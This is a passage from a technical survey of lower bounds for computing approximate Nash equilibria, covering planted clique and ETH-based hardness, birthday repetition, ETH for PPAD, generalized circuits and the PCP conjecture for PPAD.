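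An algorithm that reads the payoff tables can solve each of these games easily. It deletes the rows that give Alice −1 and solves the remaining game with a linear program, which works because the remaining payoffs always sum to 1. The theorem supports the factor log n in the exponent of an oblivious search but not the factor 1/ε², because the theorem's exponent only approaches 0.8 log n as ε shrinks.

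### Sum-of-squares relaxations

Linear programs already get around the limits above, and the sum-of-squares hierarchy is a systematic family of stronger convex relaxations that might go further. The equilibrium conditions are polynomial inequalities in the players' probabilities. The level-d relaxation assigns a number to every product of up to about d of these probabilities. These numbers must satisfy conditions that the averages of the products over a random equilibrium would satisfy. In particular, the average they imply for any squared polynomial of degree up to about d can't be negative. Semidefinite programming finds such numbers in time $n^{O(d)}$. At a low level they may not correspond to any real equilibrium, but higher levels impose more conditions.

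*Tight SoS-Degree Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Harrow, Natarajan and Wu, 2016) proves that the sum-of-squares relaxation needs about log n levels, and therefore quasi-polynomial time, to approximate the optimum when optimising over equilibria, for example when looking for one with high total payoff. It also gives a simpler hierarchy of linear programs that finds an approximate equilibrium in about the same time as the 2003 search. This hierarchy corresponds to the sum-of-squares method at log n levels, so the lower bound is tight.

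This doesn't cover the problem of finding any one equilibrium. The usual lower bound exhibits a relaxed solution that is better than every true one. No such gap exists when the task is only to find an equilibrium, because every game has one and the relaxation always has a solution too. The difficulty is in turning the relaxed solution into actual strategies, which is called *rounding*.

Pravesh Kothari and Ruta Mehta addressed this in *Sum-of-Squares meets Nash* (2018), using a model in which an algorithm sees only the relaxed solution and not the game. The algorithm produces candidate strategies one at a time, and an oracle reports whether each is an equilibrium. Many well-known rounding methods use only the relaxed solution, including the standard one for splitting a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges between them as possible. Oblivious algorithms also fit the model, since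 they ignore even the relaxed solution.

A lower bound in this model needs a large family of games that share one relaxed solution, but no two of which have an approximate equilibrium in common. The algorithm then produces the same candidates for all of them until the oracle accepts one, so the list must contain a separate candidate for each game. Kothari and Mehta proved that for some constant ε, either the relaxation or the list of candidates must have size $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$. For exact equilibria the corresponding bound is $2^{\Omega(n)}$. Both bounds match the best known algorithms up to constants in the exponent.

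The bound holds for any rounding method, but it depends on the restricted access to the payoffs. The descent algorithms fall outside the model because they compute best responses from the payoff tables at every step and use them to choose the next linear program.

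## The hardness of finding the best equilibrium

To rule out every fast algorithm, not only those of one kind, researchers have to assume that some other problem is hard. The first results under such assumptions concerned the more demanding task of finding an ε-Nash equilibrium whose welfare is within ε of the best exact equilibrium's. The 2003 search can also do this in quasi-polynomial time.

These lower bounds rest on two assumptions. One is that a clique hidden in a random graph is hard to find. The other was ETH, and its refutation falsifies the premise of every bound that assumed it, as Szeider notes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. The reductions behind those bounds are still correct, and the weaker Satisfiability Hypothesis can replace ETH. It states that satisfiability with m variables needs more than $2^{m^{1-\delta}}$ time for every fixed δ > 0. This hypothesis is still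 open and gives almost the same lower bounds.

### A clique in a random graph

In a random graph on m vertices, a fair coin toss decides whether each pair is joined. With 1,000 vertices, the expected number of cliques is about 17 for size 15 and about 0.03 for size 16, so the largest clique usually has 15 members. For large m its size is close to 2 log m. In the planted clique problem, k vertices of such a graph are secretly chosen and every pair of them is joined. The task is to find these k vertices, given only the resulting graph.

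An algorithm by Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov finds the clique in polynomial time if k is at least of order √m. Hazan and Krauthgamer's *How hard is it to approximate the best Nash equilibrium?* describes improving on √m as a well-known open problem. Feige and Krauthgamer showed that one standard hierarchy of convex relaxations needs about log m levels, and so quasi-polynomial time, even when k is only slightly below √m.

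Quasi-polynomial time is enough to find a planted clique of any size k well above 2 log m. An exhaustive search finds 3 log m members of the clique in time $m^{O(\log m)}$. A vertex outside the clique is joined to all of them with probability only $2^{-3\log m}=m^{-3}$, so the vertices joined to all of them are almost certainly the other members. Under the planted clique conjecture, no algorithm does much better than this when k is a constant multiple of log m.

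### From cliques to equilibria

In 2009 Hazan and Krauthgamer turned the graph into a game. Each player chooses a vertex. If the two vertices are joined or are the same, both players receive 1, and otherwise both receive 0. Two players who choose uniformly from the planted clique receive 1 each. But they also receive 1 each if they always choose the same vertex, so a good equilibrium need not contain any information about the clique.

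Each player therefore has a large number of extra strategies that punish an opponent who concentrates on a few vertices. Each extra strategy assigns every vertex a random number, which is 12 with probability 1/16 and 0 otherwise. When Alice plays an extra strategy against one of Bob's vertices, she gains that vertex's number and Bob loses it. If both players play extra strategies, both get 0.

If Bob plays uniformly on the planted clique, each extra strategy earns Alice the average of k random numbers with mean ¾. When k is a large enough multiple of log m, very likely none of these averages exceeds 1. If none does, it is an exact equilibrium for both players to play uniformly on the clique.

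Conversely, suppose the players earn almost 1 each in an approximate equilibrium. They must rarely use the extra strategies, because those add nothing to their combined payoff. The extra strategies are numerous enough that, for every set of 200 log m vertices, one of them pays 12 against every vertex in the set. If Bob put more than a tenth of his probability on one such set, Alice could earn more than 1.2 by switching to that strategy. Both players must therefore spread their probability over many vertices, yet nearly all the pairs they play are joined. From their strategies one can extract two sets of 200 log m vertices with at least ⅗ of the pairs between them joined. Random edges would join only about half, so the excess is evidence of the planted clique, and a further step recovers all of it.

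With the published constants, the game has $n=m^{802}$ strategies per player. This is polynomial in $m$, so $\log n$ is a constant multiple of $\log m$, and a lower bound of $m^{\Omega(\log m)}$ for cliques becomes $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$ for equilibria. The proof works for ε = 1/600 when payoffs run from −12 to 12, which is equivalent to ε = 1/14,400 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. Hazan and Krauthgamer did not try to optimise these numbers.

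### Every error below one half

*Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (Austrin, Braverman and Chlamtáč, 2013) extended the result to every ε below ½. Let ε = ½ − 6t for a small t. In the paper's game, players who choose joined vertices each get ½ + t. Each extra strategy pays 1 against a random third of the vertices and 0 against the rest, and the opponent gets 0 in both cases. If both players choose extra strategies, each gets ⅓. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the average of the two payoffs can exceed ½ only when the players choose joined vertices.

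Let t = 0.01, so that ε = 0.44, and take an ε-Nash equilibrium in which the players earn at least 0.5099 on average. The best possible average is 0.51, so each player must choose vertices with probability at least 0.99. Bob cannot put more than 0.96 of his probability on any set of order log m vertices, because some extra strategy would then earn Alice more than 0.96. She currently earns at most 0.52, so she would gain more than ε by switching. The vertices joined to at least 99% of what Alice plays have over 0.968 of Bob's probability, so there must be more of them than such a small set can hold, and the clique can again be recovered.

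The threshold ½ is exact, because Austrin and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a ½-equilibrium whose welfare is at least that of the best exact equilibrium. To see why such a ½-equilibrium exists, let (x\*, y\*) be the best exact equilibrium and suppose Alice earns at least as much there as Bob. Some column j that Bob uses pays Alice at least her equilibrium payoff, and j is a best response to x\*. If Alice can gain at most ½ by deviating from (x\*, j), this pair is enough. If she can gain more, her payoff is below ½, and so is Bob's equilibrium payoff. Let her mix x\* equally with her best response to j. Her payoff rises by at least ¼, while Bob loses at most half of his, which is less than ¼. As in the simpler construction for ½ without a welfare condition, neither player can now gain more than ½.

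In either case one player uses a single pure strategy. The algorithm therefore tries every row and every column, and for each one solves a linear program to find the other player's strategy that gives the highest total payoff.

For errors between about 0.31 and ½, a polynomial-time algorithm finds some approximate equilibrium, but finding one with near-best welfare is as hard as finding planted cliques. Austrin and colleagues warned against treating their theorem as evidence that finding an arbitrary approximate equilibrium has no PTAS. Finding the best exact equilibrium is NP-hard, whereas finding an arbitrary exact equilibrium is only PPAD-complete.

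A constant fraction of the best welfare is easier to get. *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani, 2016) describes a result of Czumaj, Fasoulakis and Jurdziński that starts from a polynomial-time algorithm for finding approximate equilibria with error ε. For any larger error, the result gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an approximate equilibrium whose welfare is within a constant factor of the best. Together with Li and Li's algorithm, this covers every error above about 0.31.

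### Birthday repetition

The planted clique conjecture is about random graphs, and random instances of a hard problem are often easy. It also seems unlikely that anyone could derive it from the worst-case hardness of satisfiability. The first lower bounds based on satisfiability used a technique that Aaronson and colleagues introduced for free games.

The proof starts with a 3SAT formula with m variables, each of which occurs in a bounded number of clauses. Irit Dinur's version of the PCP theorem lets us assume that either some assignment satisfies every clause or every assignment violates at least a constant fraction ε of them, because any formula can be converted into one with this property while multiplying its size only by a power of log m.

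Suppose Arthur picks a random condition, asks one Merlin for the values of its three variables, and asks the other Merlin for the value of one of the three. He accepts if the first Merlin's values satisfy the condition and the Merlins agree on the shared variable. The second Merlin's answers define a single assignment. If that assignment violates Arthur's condition, the first Merlin must either violate the condition or disagree with the second about at least one of its variables. Arthur therefore rejects with probability at least ε/3 when the formula is unsatisfiable.

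This isn't a free game, because the two questions depend on each other. If Arthur drew the condition and the variable independently, the variable would almost never occur in the condition, so he would usually have nothing to compare. *Birthday repetition* solves this by asking about many items at once. Arthur sends √m random conditions to one Merlin and, independently, √m random variables to the other. The conditions contain 3√m variable places, and each place holds a variable on the second Merlin's list with probability 1/√m, so the expected number of matches is 3. Arthur checks every match and accepts automatically if there are none. The name comes from the birthday paradox, in which two people in a group of only 23 are likely to share a birthday.

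Let n be the number of pairs of a question and an answer that a Merlin can have. A list of √m variables has $2^{\sqrt m}$ possible answers, and there are at most $m^{\sqrt m}=2^{\sqrt m\log m}$ lists. Ignoring the factor log m in the exponent,

$$n=2^{\sqrt m},\qquad m=\log^2 n,\qquad 2^m=2^{\log^2 n}=n^{\log n}.$$

For instance, a formula with 10,000 variables gives lists of 100 variables, and each list has $2^{100}$ possible answers. If n is $2^{100}$, then $n^{\log n}$ is $2^{10000}$, the number of assignments to the whole formula. An algorithm for free games that runs much faster than $n^{\log n}$ would therefore solve satisfiability much faster than trying all assignments. Under ETH, the lower bound is $n^{\tilde\Omega(\log n)}$, where the tilde hides powers of log log n. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, it is $n^{(\log n)^{1-\delta}}$ for every fixed δ > 0.

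The square root comes from a trade-off. With lists of length b, the expected number of matches is 3b²/m. If b is $m^{0.4}$, this tends to zero, and Arthur almost always accepts without checking anything. If b is $m^{0.6}$, he finds many matches, but log n grows to $m^{0.6}$ and the lower bound falls to about $2^{(\log n)^{1.67}}$. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, even a cleverer test could not use much shorter lists. If lists of length $m^{0.4}$ were enough, the sampling algorithm for free games would solve satisfiability in time about $2^{m^{0.8}}$, which the hypothesis rules out.

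Each Merlin sees a list, so his answer about one variable can depend on the others on it. Aaronson and colleagues prove that this dependence doesn't help the Merlins much, by turning any strategy for the lists into a strategy for the original game with one condition and one variable. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein later avoided the difficulty with an argument that Deligkas and colleagues set out. They split the variables and the conditions into about √m fixed blocks each, so that no variable block has more than a constant number of matches with any condition block. The first Merlin gets a random variable block and the second a random condition block. Each variable is in only one block, so the first Merlin's answers amount to a single assignment.

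The construction places the conditions into blocks one at a time. A variable block has at most a constant times √m matches in total, so only a small fraction of the condition blocks can have reached the limit on matches with it. Each condition has only three variables, so some condition block always has room. Since no pair of blocks has many matches, the violated conditions of an unsatisfiable formula must be spread over a constant fraction of the m pairs, and Arthur picks a pair that contains a violation with constant probability. There are now only about √m questions, which is about log n.

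This arithmetic is a second reason the same running time appears for so many problems. The algorithms guess about log n items of log n bits each, and the reduction encodes a formula with log² n variables as an instance of size n.

### Other problems with matching bounds

Aaronson and colleagues prove a lower bound of $n^{\tilde\Omega(\log n/\varepsilon)}$ for free games under ETH. It matches the sampling algorithm's dependence on n, but its exponent has 1/ε where the algorithm's has 1/ε². They also prove a lower bound of $n^{\tilde\Omega(\log n)}$ for dense constraint problems in which the number of values grows polynomially with the number of variables. Nobody had previously explained why the known algorithms for these problems did not run in polynomial time.

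Hazan and Krauthgamer note that the assumed hardness of planted clique, like ETH, implies that finding the densest set of h vertices in a graph is hard. The planted clique has the greatest possible density, and any algorithm that finds a sufficiently dense set of the same size can be used to find the clique.

For the problem of finding the best separable state in dimension d, quantum proofs with about √m qubits give a lower bound of $d^{\Omega(\log d)}$ on the running time under ETH, which matches the running time of the conjectured algorithm.

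In a Bayesian game, each player has private information, their *type*, and a pure strategy picks an action for each type. Austrin and colleagues found that, as with two-prover games, independence between the types lowers the complexity from NP-hard to quasi-polynomial. If the types can be correlated, it is NP-hard to tell games with an exact pure equilibrium from games without even a 0.004-approximate one. If the types are independent and uniform, and a pure equilibrium exists, a quasi-polynomial algorithm finds an approximate one for any fixed error. At an error of 1/30, finding one is as hard as finding planted cliques.

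### From free games to the best equilibrium

Braverman, Ko and Weinstein (2014), in a paper on approximating the best Nash equilibrium, turn a free game into a bimatrix game by letting each player choose a single question and an answer to it. If a strategy for Alice were instead a complete plan with an answer for every question, she would have far too many strategies. Both players receive about 1 if Arthur would accept and 0 otherwise. The players now choose the questions, which Arthur would have chosen at random, so they can cheat by agreeing on one pair of questions that is easy to answer and always playing it.

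Braverman and colleagues deter this with extra strategies like those of Hazan and Krauthgamer. Bob can name a set of variables whose size is a small constant times √m. If Alice's list contains any of them, he gains a large constant K and she loses K. When Alice's lists are uniformly random, they contain a named variable so rarely that Bob earns less than 0.9 this way. He therefore prefers the payoff of 1 from answering correctly. If Alice favours certain variables, Bob can name those and earn at least 2. So in any approximate equilibrium, after setting aside a small part of each player's probability, no variable appears more than five times as often as it would under uniform play.

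If the formula is satisfiable, the game has an equilibrium in which both players get a payoff of 1. If it isn't, a given constraint between two variables comes up at most 25 times as often as it should, and the average payoff in any approximate equilibrium is at most a constant times the fraction of constraints that can be satisfied at once. This fraction has to be tiny for the argument to work, so Braverman and colleagues use a stronger PCP theorem, by Moshkovitz and Raz, that makes it as small as desired but increases the formula's size from m to $m^{1+o(1)}$. They state their lower bound under ETH as $n^{\tilde\Omega(\log n)}$, but Deligkas and colleagues point out that the proof supports only $n^{(\log n)^{1-o(1)}}$. The Satisfiability Hypothesis gives a bound of the same form.

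It holds unconditionally that a polynomial-time algorithm for the best equilibrium, at some small constant error, would solve satisfiability in time $2^{m^{1/2+o(1)}}$. This is far faster than refuting ETH requires.

The constant K must grow as the target payoff shrinks, so after rescaling to payoffs between 0 and 1 the theorem covers only very small ε. Deligkas and colleagues raised the limit to every ε below ⅛ with a different kind of punishment. Each of Alice's extra strategies is a set containing half of Bob's questions, and she wins slightly less than 4 from Bob if his question is in her set. If Bob chooses his questions uniformly, each of these strategies earns her slightly less than 2. She already earns 1 when the Merlins have perfect answers, so she can gain slightly less than 1 by switching. If Bob's choice is even slightly uneven, some half of the questions has total probability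 above ½, and Alice's gain exceeds the permitted error. Payoffs run from about −4 to 4, so an error of almost 1 becomes almost ⅛ on the scale from 0 to 1.

This game needs an extra strategy for every subset containing half the questions, or roughly $2^q$ strategies for q questions. This number is polynomial in n only because the fixed blocks leave about log n questions. The punishment also keeps the players so close to uniform that Dinur's PCP theorem suffices, and its smaller increase in the formula's size gives the full $n^{\tilde\Omega(\log n)}$ lower bound under ETH. The welfare target is the best welfare of any ε-Nash equilibrium, which can be higher than that of any exact equilibrium.

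| Result | Assumption | Errors covered | Time needed for near-best welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazan and Krauthgamer | Planted clique conjecture | A small constant | $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$ |
| Austrin and colleagues | Planted clique conjecture | Every ε < ½ | $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$ |
| Braverman and colleagues | ETH (refuted) | A small constant | $n^{(\log n)^{1-o(1)}}$ |
| Deligkas and colleagues | ETH (refuted) | Every ε < ⅛ | $n^{\tilde\Omega(\log n)}$ |
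| Austrin and colleagues | None | ε = ½ | Polynomial time is enough |

With the Satisfiability Hypothesis in place of ETH, both bounds based on satisfiability become $n^{(\log n)^{1-\delta}}$ for every fixed δ > 0.

### Conditions other than welfare

Conditions other than welfare also make approximate equilibria hard to find. In the game that Deligkas and colleagues construct, a satisfiable formula gives an ε-Nash equilibrium in which each player's payoff is ⅝ after rescaling. They then add one new strategy for each player. A player who uses it against any old strategy gets ⅝ + ε, and the opponent gets 0. If both use their new strategies, each gets 1.

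If the formula is satisfiable, the old equilibrium survives, because switching to the new strategy gains exactly ε. If it is unsatisfiable, the old game pays too little to hold the players, and every ε-Nash equilibrium puts more than 6/7 of each player's probability on the new strategy. Many questions about the extended game therefore have the answer "yes" only when the formula is satisfiable, including whether there is an ε-Nash equilibrium in which

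- Alice uses only strategies from a given set;
- Alice uses no strategy with probability above a given limit;
- Alice's payoff, or the players' total payoff, is at most a given amount.

The same construction shows that it is hard to decide whether a game has two ε-Nash equilibria that are far apart, or a well-supported ε-Nash equilibrium with large supports. The question about large supports is trivial for ordinary ε-Nash equilibria, because players can give any strategy a tiny probability with almost no effect on their payoffs. Deligkas and colleagues list ten such problems in total and show that, under ETH, each needs quasi-polynomial time for every ε below ⅛.

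Austrin and colleagues had already used a similar extra strategy to prove that finding a second, clearly different equilibrium is as hard as finding planted cliques. They proved the same hardness for finding an ε-Nash equilibrium with supports smaller than a certain multiple of log n, for every ε below ½.

These results do not show that finding an arbitrary equilibrium is hard. In the extended game of Deligkas and colleagues, the two new strategies form an exact equilibrium that is easy to find. To adapt the block technique to finding an arbitrary equilibrium, Rubinstein had to replace satisfiability with End-of-Line, whose instances always have a solution.

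## The hardness of finding any equilibrium

A reduction from satisfiability is unlikely to show that finding *any* ε-Nash equilibrium is hard, for the reason that Megiddo and Papadimitriou gave for exact equilibria. Every game, including a game built from an unsatisfiable formula, has an equilibrium, and that equilibrium would prove that the formula has no solution. If the game had about $2^{\sqrt m}$ strategies per player, as in birthday repetition, the proof could be checked in time $2^{O(\sqrt m)}$. Every known algorithm for satisfiability takes far longer than that.

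The lower bounds for finding any equilibrium therefore start from End-of-Line, which always has a solution, and assume that it takes exponential time.

### ETH for PPAD

Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015), in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?*, stated this assumption, which researchers now call ETH for PPAD. An instance is a pair of circuits S and P with m input bits, m output bits and at most Õ(m) gates each, where the tilde hides a power of log m. The conjecture is that finding an end of a path other than the given one takes time

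$$2^{\tilde\Omega(m)},$$

which means at least $2^{m/(\log m)^c}$ for some constant c. Trying every m-bit name takes about $2^m$ evaluations of the circuits, so the conjecture leaves room only for savings of a power of log m in the exponent.

The main evidence for the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD is that an algorithm able to evaluate the successor and predecessor circuits S and P, but not to look inside them, provably needs exponentially many evaluations to solve End-of-the-Line. An algorithm that reads the circuits might do better, although Rubinstein considers a refutation of the hypothesis unlikely.

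### Circuits with cycles

Generalized circuits connect equilibrium problems to End-of-Line. Each node of such a circuit holds a number between 0 and 1 and is the output of exactly one gate. A gate can output a constant, copy a number, multiply it by a constant, add two numbers (capped at 1), subtract one number from another (but not below 0) or compare two numbers. The wires may form cycles, so there may be no order in which to compute the values. The task is to find numbers that satisfy every gate to within ε, which Brouwer's theorem guarantees exist.

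Suppose a comparison gate outputs 1 if its input is below ½ and 0 if it is above, and its output is fed back as its input. Neither 0 nor 1 is a consistent value. But a comparison gate may output any value when the two numbers it compares are within ε of each other, so at ε = 0.1 every number from 0.4 to 0.6 is a solution.

Rubinstein proved that for some constant ε this problem is PPAD-complete, by reducing an End-of-Line instance of size m to a circuit with Õ(m) gates. Under ETH for PPAD, the problem therefore takes time $2^{\tilde\Omega(m)}$. His constant was small and unknown. *Pure-Circuit* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) later proved hardness for every ε below 0.1, and *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for every ε above 1/6.

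So far every gate has had to hold, but the PCP conjecture for PPAD concerns a problem in which a fraction δ of the gates may fail completely. Babichenko and his co-authors conjectured that for some constants ε and δ above 0, End-of-Line still reduces to this problem by a quasilinear reduction, which produces a circuit of size Õ(m). *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) uses a weaker version of the conjecture, that the problem is PPAD-hard, which allows the circuit to be polynomially larger than the instance.

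The name comes from the PCP theorem for NP, which concerns proofs that a reader can check by looking at a few random places. Here the proof is the list of numbers, rounded to a constant number of bits each. The reader checks 300 gates chosen at random. If every gate holds, the check always passes. If more than 1% of the gates fail, it passes with probability at most $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%.

The problem is hard only if the permitted fraction δ is not too large. If removing a few gates leaves only short cycles, an algorithm can leave those gates unsatisfied, solve each small group of mutually dependent gates separately, and compute everything else in order. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* uses this idea to give explicit values of δ above which certain forms of the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

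### From a network to two players

Babichenko and colleagues showed that the two conjectures together imply a lower bound of $n^{\tilde\Omega(\log n)}$ for two-player games. They first turn the circuit into a polymatrix game on a network, whose players we call nodes to distinguish them from Alice and Bob. Each node has three neighbours and two strategies, 0 and 1. Its probability of playing 1 represents a number in the circuit.

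The reduction does arithmetic with small groups of nodes. To make node v hold half the number at node u, it adds a node w. Node w earns half of u's number by playing 0 and v's number by playing 1, while v earns 1 whenever it plays differently from w. Suppose u is at 0.6. If v is above 0.3, w does better by playing 1, so v does better by playing 0 and its probability of playing 1 falls. If v is below 0.3, the reverse happens, so only 0.3 is stable.

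A number that feeds many gates must be copied, and each copy can add an error of ε. The errors could add up to about ε log m along a tree of copies, which is too much when ε is constant. The reduction therefore converts each such number into a row of about 1/ε bits, copies the bits, whose errors don't accumulate, and converts each row back into a number. This keeps the network's size at Õ(m).

Let the network have M nodes on each side, with edges only between the sides. Alice controls one side and Bob the other. The reduction divides each side into √M blocks of at most 2√M nodes, chosen so that at most 18 edges run between any two blocks. Alice picks one of her blocks and a strategy for every node in it, Bob does the same, and each receives what their nodes earn on the edges between the two blocks.

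Alice might prefer to play only her most profitable blocks. The construction prevents this by adding two copies of Althöfer's game, the one used to prove the lower bound for oblivious algorithms. In each copy, one player hides in the block they picked in the main game, and the other names half of the hider's blocks and wins if that block is among them. As before, the hider has to choose almost uniformly in any approximate equilibrium. The main game's payoffs are at most a small constant λ of order δ², so the gain from favouring a profitable block is too small to make up for being found more often.

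With M = 10,000, Alice has 100 blocks, up to $2^{200}$ ways to play each, and about $2^{96}$ sets to name as a seeker. That gives her about $2^{303}$ strategies, and $2^M$ is then about $n^{33}$. In general log n is of order √M, which is Õ(√m), so

$$2^{\tilde\Omega(m)}=2^{\tilde\Omega(\log^2 n)}=n^{\tilde\Omega(\log n)} .$$

The PCP conjecture is necessary here because a player's payoff is an average. Any particular pair of blocks comes up only once in M plays, so a node that plays badly lowers Alice's payoff in the main game by a fraction of about 1/M. An ε-Nash equilibrium for Alice and Bob makes the average gain over all nodes small, but it can leave a small fraction of the nodes far from equilibrium. Babichenko and colleagues call this a weak approximate equilibrium, in which at most a fraction δ of the players can gain more than ε. They prove that their conjecture is equivalent to the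 hardness of finding one in networks of this kind.

### Rubinstein's route around the conjecture

Nobody could prove the PCP conjecture at the time, but in 2016 Rubinstein proved almost the same lower bound without it. There is a constant ε > 0 such that, under ETH for PPAD, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium of a bimatrix game takes time

$$n^{(\log n)^{1-o(1)}} .$$

In particular, bimatrix games have no PTAS if ETH for PPAD holds.

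In a game with about $2^{\sqrt m}$ strategies per player, each strategy can record about √m bits. Rubinstein's proof therefore needs only conditions that involve about √m values each. These are easier to obtain than gates, which involve two or three values.

Earlier proofs had already embedded End-of-Line in a continuous function f from an m-dimensional cube to itself. Each vertex of the graph corresponds to a small region of the cube, and each path becomes a path through neighbouring regions. Along a path, f moves points from one region to the next, and almost everywhere else it moves them in a single default direction. The only points that f hardly moves are near the ends of paths. Using such functions, Rubinstein had shown that it is PPAD-hard to find a point x where f(x) is within ε of x in *every* coordinate.

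Neighbouring regions differ in only one coordinate, so f moves points on a path very little when averaged over all coordinates. In 2016 Rubinstein solved this problem with an error-correcting code, which replaces each name with a longer string, a codeword, so that any two codewords differ in at least a constant fraction of their positions. If two names of 1,000 bits differ in one bit, the root-mean-square distance between them is 0.03. If their codewords differ in a tenth of their positions, the distance is 0.32, whatever the codewords' length. When the paths run between codewords, finding a point x that f moves by a root-mean-square distance of less than ε is PPAD-hard, so a solution remains hard to find even if it may be wrong in a small fraction of the coordinates.

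In the PCP theorem for NP, the test can reject a string that is far from every codeword. Rejection has no obvious counterpart when a solution always exists, but the default direction provides one. If a point is far from every codeword, f moves it in that direction, so the point can't be an approximate fixed point.

This step alone showed that, for some constants ε and δ, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium in games with m players and two strategies each requires $2^{\Omega(m)}$ payoff queries, even if a fraction δ of the players may be dissatisfied. That settled a question about such games.

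**Players who imitate each other.** Alice's mixed strategy describes a point $x^A$ in the cube, and Bob's describes $x^B$. Alice's payoff rises as $x^A$ gets closer to $x^B$, and Bob's rises as $x^B$ gets closer to $f(x^A)$. Both players are therefore satisfied only when $x^A=x^B=f(x^A)$. For example, in one dimension with f(x) = 1 − x/2, if Alice is at 0.5, Bob wants to move to 0.75, and then Alice wants to move there too. Both are satisfied only at ⅔, the fixed point of f.

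A payoff depends on one pure strategy of each player, which fixes only about √m coordinates of Alice's point. But Bob's payoffs must compare his coordinates with coordinates of $f(x^A)$, and each of these may depend on the whole of $x^A$. Rubinstein therefore needed a function f for which any one output coordinate can be computed from $m^{1/2+o(1)}$ input coordinates. This requirement seems to conflict with the code, since an average bit of a codeword has to depend on a constant fraction of the bits of the name.

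Rubinstein makes each step local by computing only the change from one codeword to the next. He reduces End-of-Line to a version in which each step along a path changes a constant number of bits of the vertex's name, each new bit depends on a constant number of old ones, and a short counter inside the name shows which bits are about to change. Because his code is linear, the encoding of a difference is the difference of the encodings. Each position of the next codeword therefore depends only on the same position of the current codeword, the counter, and the few bits that determine the change.

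In this version of End-of-Line, however, only some strings are valid names, and checking whether a string is valid can require reading all of it. Rubinstein attaches a probabilistically checkable proof to each codeword to show that its name is valid. But f must then also produce the proof for the next name along the path, and the trick with differences doesn't apply because these proofs aren't linear.

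In a simplified version of Rubinstein's construction, a name is valid if a certain low-degree polynomial Ψ(x, y) is zero at every point of a grid with about √m rows and √m columns. The standard proof consists of two further polynomials. The first, Ψ′, uses each row's values as coefficients, so computing one of its values takes about √m values of Ψ. The second does the same with the columns of Ψ′, so each of its values depends on all m grid points. Rubinstein omits the second polynomial and has the verifier compute the sums that it would have been used to check, which takes about √m values of Ψ′. Computing a value of the proof and verifying the proof then each take only about √m values. This is more than the constant or polylogarithmic number of bits that a verifier usually reads, but it is small enough for a game.

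**Assembling the game.** The verifier uses only (½ + o(1)) log m random bits, so it has $m^{1/2+o(1)}$ possible checks. Each check becomes a player on Alice's side of a polymatrix game, whose strategies are the possible values of the bits that the check reads. Each player on Bob's side assigns values to a block of $m^{1/2+o(1)}$ coordinates. Everything must work even if someone alters a small fraction of the bits that a check reads, because in an approximate equilibrium some players may behave badly. Alice and Bob then each control one side by picking a player and a strategy for it, and Althöfer's game makes them pick the players almost uniformly. The bimatrix game has

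$$n=2^{m^{1/2+o(1)}}$$

strategies per player, so time $2^{\tilde\Omega(m)}$ for End-of-Line becomes $n^{(\log n)^{1-o(1)}}$ for the game.

### A problem that needs the conjecture

Rubinstein's theorem removed the original purpose of the PCP conjecture. Researchers continued to use the conjecture for other lower bounds, but it could be false, or a direct proof might make it unnecessary, as had happened with bimatrix games. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, April 2026) identifies a problem from economics whose lower bound cannot be proved without also proving the conjecture.

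In a Fisher market, buyers with fixed budgets buy divisible goods. At an equilibrium, every good sells out and each buyer gets the best bundle they can afford at the going prices. An approximate equilibrium relaxes this by letting each buyer get any affordable bundle worth at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best one. For δ = ½, a polynomial-time algorithm finds one by maximising the product of the buyers' utilities and then finding suitable prices. Deligkas and colleagues proved that if the PCP conjecture holds, finding one is PPAD-hard for some constant δ > 0, even if all buyers have the same budget and each good's value to a buyer rises linearly up to a cap.

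They also proved the converse, that if the problem is PPAD-hard for some constant δ in a broad class of markets that includes these, then the PCP conjecture is true. Economists had studied the market problem for its own sake. It doesn't explicitly allow any of its conditions to fail, since all the goods must sell out and every buyer must get a nearly optimal bundle.

They restated the conjecture without numbers to make such proofs easier. In the problem Pure-Circuit, each node holds 0, 1 or a third value ⊥ ("neither"). A NAND gate outputs 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 if at least one input is 0. A PURIFY gate copies an input of 0 or 1 to both of its outputs, and if the input is ⊥, at least one output must still be 0 or 1. The PCP conjecture, in the form that requires only PPAD-hardness, is equivalent to the claim that, for some constant δ > 0, it is PPAD-hard to satisfy all but a fraction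 δ of these gates. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) starts from this version to derive constant-error hardness in its study of markets that allocate goods without money.

### The PCP theorem for PPAD

OpenAI proved the conjecture in October 2026, in the quasilinear form that Babichenko and colleagues had asked for. An unreleased model produced the proof, and *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced it as part of a collection of results. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) on Lance Fortnow's site lists it as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD".

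The size of the circuit determines what the theorem implies for two-player games. Suppose the reduction from End-of-Line had produced a circuit with $M=m^c$ gates. The block construction would then give a game with log n of order $\sqrt M=m^{c/2}$, and the lower bound would be

$$2^m=2^{(\log n)^{2/c}},$$

ignoring powers of log m in the exponent. At c = 1.5 the exponent is about $(\log n)^{1.33}$, which is still more than polynomial but well short of the $\log^2 n$ in the 2003 search. At c = 2 the bound is a polynomial in n, which proves nothing. For example, an instance with m = 10,000 would give a circuit with $10^8$ gates and blocks of about 10,000 nodes, so the game would already have about $2^{10000}$ strategies, as many as End-of-Line has names. Babichenko and colleagues accordingly note that a lower bound of $2^{M^\alpha}$ on circuits with M gates is enough for a quasi-polynomial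 bound if α is above ½. A quasilinear reduction has c = 1 and loses only powers of log m.

With this theorem, their block construction needs only ETH for PPAD and gives a lower bound of $n^{\tilde\Omega(\log n)}$ for some constant ε. This is slightly stronger than Rubinstein's bound, because his game has $2^{m^{1/2+o(1)}}$ strategies. The factor $m^{o(1)}$ in that exponent may grow faster than any power of log m, whereas the block construction adds only a factor polynomial in log m.

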